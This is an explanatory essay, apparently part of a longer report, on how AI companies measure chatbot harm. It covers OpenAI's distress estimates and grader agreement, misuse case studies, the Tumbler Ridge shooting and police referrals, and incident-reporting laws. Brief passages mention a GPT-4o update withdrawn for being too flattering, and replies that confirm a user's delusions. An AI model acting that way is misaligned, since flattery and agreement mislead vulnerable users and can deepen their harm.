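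OpenAI's handling times need even more care. For each broad category of violation, OpenAI reports the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory contains. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 notices with a median of 100 hours, and two others have two and three notices with medians of one and two hours. The category's median would be two hours, although at least 500 of the notices took 100 hours or more.

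Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that are subject to the law, and Anthropic says the law's reporting templates do not always suit such a service. The template's main counts do not include the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A better-trained model could prevent thousands of harmful replies and leave Anthropic with fewer moderation actions to report.

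The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) tested OpenAI's reporting form for EU users on 16 September 2025. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, talked to ChatGPT about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, and reported harmful replies. They received no response to 19 of their 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test involved one account on one day, and staff may have read a report without answering it. If nobody acted on the unanswered reports, they may not have lengthened OpenAI's median handling time, because EU rules let companies exclude such notices from it.

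### Misuse cases

Both companies also publish case studies of people who used their models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that sounded more natural and engaging than those in traditional scams. Some belonged to a "pig butchering" network, which wins victims' trust before stealing their savings.

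Unlike ban counts, case studies can cover what an operation does outside the assistant. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group of accounts that promoted a fake Israel-based think tank and an index praising Russia. The report concludes that the campaign seems to have reached fairly small audiences. In a ban count, these accounts would have the same weight as accounts behind a campaign that reached millions.

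Companies choose which cases of misuse to publish, and can describe only those they caught. An increase from five published cases one year to ten the next could reflect more misuse, better investigations or more staff to write reports. The cases are useful for learning how people do harm with assistants, but not for estimating how often they do.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many conversations showed signs of three problems: suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to ChatGPT that may interfere with a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

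| Problem | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. According to the Australian Psychological Society, the figures in the first column amount to about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, based on the more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

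The share of users is higher than the share of messages because a single conversation is enough to count a person, even if their other messages that week are about recipes or homework. It is more useful for planning support because it counts people, but it is also more sensitive to false alarms. Suppose software wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a typical user sends 100 messages a week. The errors would add only 0.001 percentage points to the share of messages, but they would wrongly flag 0.1% of users, which is two-thirds of the 0.15% that OpenAI reported for suicidal planning.

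OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It doesn't publish its error rates, so the true shares could be well above or below its estimates. It warns that these estimates may change substantially as its methods and users change.

A weekly estimate doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people had such conversations every week, or about 62 million if different people did each week. The first case would call for sustained help for a smaller group, and the second for good replies to people in a brief crisis. OpenAI could distinguish the two cases by checking how many of the people counted in one week reappear in later weeks.

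### Three measures of the same improvement

OpenAI also used three methods to measure how much an update to its GPT-5 model improved replies. It estimated how often replies in real conversations fell short of its standard. Software graded replies to more than 1,000 especially difficult test conversations for each problem, and psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. The table gives the fall in substandard replies under each method.

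| Problem | Real conversations | Difficult tests, graded by software | Difficult conversations, graded by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

All three methods showed an improvement for every problem, which is good evidence that the replies moved towards OpenAI's standard. But the tests are only a rough guide to the size of the change. In the tests, replies about psychosis improved much more than replies about suicide, while in real conversations the improvement was the same for both. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic.

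The clinicians compared the update with an older model, GPT-4o, while the other two methods compared it with an earlier version of GPT-5. Their lower figures could also come from disagreement about what counts as a good reply. Two clinicians rating the same reply reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck. If half of the replies were bad and the clinicians guessed, they would agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, is

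κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 74% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, κ is 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If 80% of the replies were good, chance agreement would be 68% and κ would be only 0.19. OpenAI describes the clinicians' reliability as fair.

Disagreement of this size can make a real improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose each clinician independently makes the right judgement 85% of the time, which would produce about 74% agreement. If the true share of bad replies fell from 40% to 14%, a drop of 65%, the clinicians would record a fall from 43% to 25%, a drop of only 42%. The true improvement could therefore be larger than the clinicians' results show, but those results can't confirm that it is.

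OpenAI uses the same written guides, which it calls taxonomies, to teach the model how to reply and to track its performance. A model trained on a guide should score well when software grades it against that guide, whether or not the guide describes what helps someone in danger. The 97% score for emotional reliance is the share of test replies that complied with OpenAI's guide, not the share of psychologists who would approve of them.

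### Why better replies may not mean fewer injuries

OpenAI graded replies but did not track what happened to the people who received them. Someone may attempt suicide after an excellent reply, or stay safe after a poor one because a friend calls that evening. If bad replies cause some injuries, fewer bad replies should mean fewer injuries, but the size of the reduction depends on which replies improved.

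Suppose ten of 1,000 substandard replies describe a method of suicide, and the other 990 leave out a helpline or are slightly too agreeable. An update that fixed 650 of the 990 would cut substandard replies by 65% but leave the ten most dangerous in place. Fixing only those ten would lower the rate by 1%, though it might save more lives. OpenAI could report the most serious failures separately, as platforms could with severe posts.

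The percentages are also given without a baseline rate. If 10% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received a substandard reply each week, a 65% fall would spare 78,000 of them, but if only 0.1% did, it would spare 780.

An average may understate the risk of long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its model's safety performance can degrade during longer interactions, Gizmodo reported. In October 2025 the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a test of long, difficult conversations. If that means 95% of conversations go well from start to finish, one in 20 goes wrong. If it means 95% of replies are acceptable, and failures are independent, a person who receives 20 replies in such conversations has a 64% chance of getting at least one bad one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real conversations should go better, because OpenAI selected the test cases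 for their likelihood of failure.

Even if suicides among users fell after the update, it would be hard to attribute this to better replies. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis helplines, sent sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Any of these changes, or something unrelated to ChatGPT, might have contributed.

OpenAI could learn more by releasing a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first, then asking people with and without it for permission to follow up on their health. If 1% of people with signs of suicidal planning attempt suicide within three months, detecting a drop to 0.9% would take about 150,000 people in each group. The two groups together would equal a quarter of the people OpenAI identifies as showing such signs in one week. Consent would be the main obstacle, because the people in greatest danger might be the least likely to agree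 or to answer later.

OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models. This will produce a series of test scores, but the company warned that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. Regrading a fixed set of old conversations with each new method would show how much of any change came from the grading method.

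### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home and then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. About 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

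OpenAI's systems for detecting misuse, including the furthering of violence, flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account before the attack, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) that staff considered telling the police. About a dozen employees debated it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Standard. OpenAI decided against it because the account's use did not meet its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, as the police confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

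The ban in June would have counted as a success on almost every operational metric, and the shooting would not have changed the figures. The ban would have added one to the action count. It would also have raised the proactive rate, because OpenAI's own software found the account, and precision, because the ban was correct. If the ban was fast, it would have lowered time-to-action too.

The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that it has a system for spotting banned users who return, but that it discovered her second account only after her name became public. The victims' families dispute that there were safeguards to evade. Their lawsuit, quoted in the AI Incident Database, alleges that she followed OpenAI's own instructions for opening a new account after a ban. A count of bans doesn't distinguish users who leave for good from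 those who return.

A company could directly measure and publish the share of users banned for violence who open another account within, say, 90 days, and how long it takes to find them. The share would still leave out returning users whom the company fails to recognise. OpenAI could use suspects whom police identify independently to estimate how many it misses, much as Meta could estimate its recall for new abuse images.

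It is unclear how much ChatGPT contributed to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In September 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published what it described as the attacker's conversations with the chatbot, but it did not disclose its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026). British Columbia sued OpenAI in California that month, alleging that the company had failed to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has yet tested the claims or applied a duty to warn police to an AI company, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026).

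If the published conversations are genuine, the assistant's replies matter as much as the missed referral. A company would then need to report what the model told violent users before anyone intervened, and whether the intervention stopped them.

### Referrals to the police

After the attack, OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police. It can now report a threat that it considers imminent and credible even if the user has not revealed a target, means and timing. OpenAI said it would have reported the attacker's first account under the new rules, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the company's failure to report the account.

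OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it gave no earlier figure for comparison and no number of arrests. Looser referral criteria would be expected to produce a rise since the shooting, even if users had become no more violent.

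Looser criteria for referring accounts to the police will usually catch more attackers, but also many more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose staff review 10,000 accounts, ten of which belong to people who will attack someone. A strict threshold might lead to 50 referrals, including three of the ten, and a looser one to 200, including five. With the looser threshold, the police could stop two more attackers, but they would also investigate 148 more people who posed no such threat. Referrals quadruple in this example, while the number of attackers identified rises by two-thirds.

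OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the case to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received only his side of the conversation. The other report is about cyberstalking in Florida.

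The Brazilian case shows that a referral can reach the right police force and lead it to act. It can't show that the referral prevented a killing, because nobody knows what the man would have done. If he turned out to be innocent, the case would also show the harm a mistaken referral can do. OpenAI could ask police for feedback on every referral and publish how many concerned a person with a weapon, a plan or an identified target. It should also count attacks by people whose accounts it had reviewed but not referred.

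OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. Like Rijo, Constantin (2026) describes the report in *ChatGPT teen safety* as part of a package that also limits what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone. OpenAI says the report will cover how effective its safeguards are, but it has not committed to particular metrics. If it publishes only how many chats it ended, readers won't know whether those users calmed down, opened a new chat or went to another company's assistant.

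### Which lessons carry over from platforms

Ban counts are as ambiguous as removal counts, and the overturn rate depends just as heavily on who appeals. Sampling also works well for AI assistants, because the company has a record of most conversations and can label a random sample, as Pinterest does with posts. However, reading private conversations intrudes on users more than reading posts they chose to publish.

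User reports are less useful for AI assistants than in other fields, because the user may be the only person who reads the conversation and may not recognise the danger. A person with a delusion might welcome a reply that confirms it. A company that relied on complaints would hear more from people annoyed by refusals than from people harmed when the model agreed with them, so it would have a reason to make the model more agreeable.

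Counting views of harmful content works for platforms but not for AI assistants. One post on a platform can reach a million people, and the company can protect most of them by removing it early. With an assistant, one fault in the model can produce similar bad replies in thousands of conversations. The company can't remove those replies before anyone reads them, but it can change the model for everyone at once. Figures for assistants should therefore identify the model version, because a six-month average could hide a bad version that was online for a week.

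OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. Researchers could use sudden changes like this as they used Facebook outages in Germany. If emergency calls or hospital admissions among heavy users rose when a model became more agreeable and fell when the company withdrew the update, the model's replies would be a plausible cause. However, researchers could detect only effects that appear quickly if the version was short-lived, and they would need to know who had used it.

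Harm that builds over weeks is harder to detect by grading one reply at a time. Suppose a lonely man talks to an assistant for four hours every evening. Each reply is kind, and many suggest that he see his friends, but after two months he has stopped seeing them. A reviewer could approve every message and miss the problem. The relevant measure would track the same person's hours of use, sleep and contact with other people over time, and compare them with those of similar users who had reminders or limits. Companies already have data on hours of use, but they would have to ask users about sleep and social contact.

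Surveys and experiments with holdout groups may work even better for assistants than for platforms. On a platform, changing one person's feed also affects the people they talk to, which makes the groups harder to compare. Most conversations with an assistant involve only one person, so the company can give two groups different safeguards with less spillover. This advantage does not extend to harm to others, because the injured person is outside the experiment and the outcome could be found only in police or hospital records.

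### Laws that require incident reports

Some new laws require AI companies to report harm instead of activity, but their definitions are narrow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

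SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes. Its definition of a reportable incident covers deaths or injuries caused by a stolen model or by a model its developer can no longer control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from events such as a biological weapons attack. A shooting by someone who had discussed violence with an assistant, or a suicide after weeks of conversation with one, would not normally qualify. A year without reports under this law would therefore be little evidence that assistants had not hurt anyone.

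California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs by responding like a person. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The state will publish data from these reports.

The number of crisis referrals, like a removal count, could double without any change in the danger to users, for example if the chatbot started showing a helpline number whenever someone mentioned sadness. It would be more informative alongside the share of referred users who contacted the helpline and the share who found it helpful. Operators could measure clicks on a helpline link, but only the helplines or the users could report what happened next.

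### Incident databases

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm from any source, mostly the press. They include cases that the laws leave out, such as Tumbler Ridge, but only once a case becomes public, which usually requires a police investigation, a lawsuit or a relative who finds the conversations. If a user deletes the chats, or the family never looks, a death will not appear even if the assistant contributed to it.

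The number of entries can also rise because journalists are paying more attention. After one widely reported lawsuit, other families may check a relative's phone and find older cases. Many entries contain allegations that no court has examined, such as the families' claim about how the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened her second account. Adding up the entries would mix proven harm with harm the assistant may not have caused.

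Researchers could estimate how many cases are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose a database contains 40 deaths in which an assistant allegedly played a part, and a separate review of coroners' files finds 30, with ten deaths on both lists. The database contains a third of the coroners' cases, so its 40 entries suggest a total of about 120. This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. If news coverage made some cases more likely to appear on both lists, the true total would be higher than 120.
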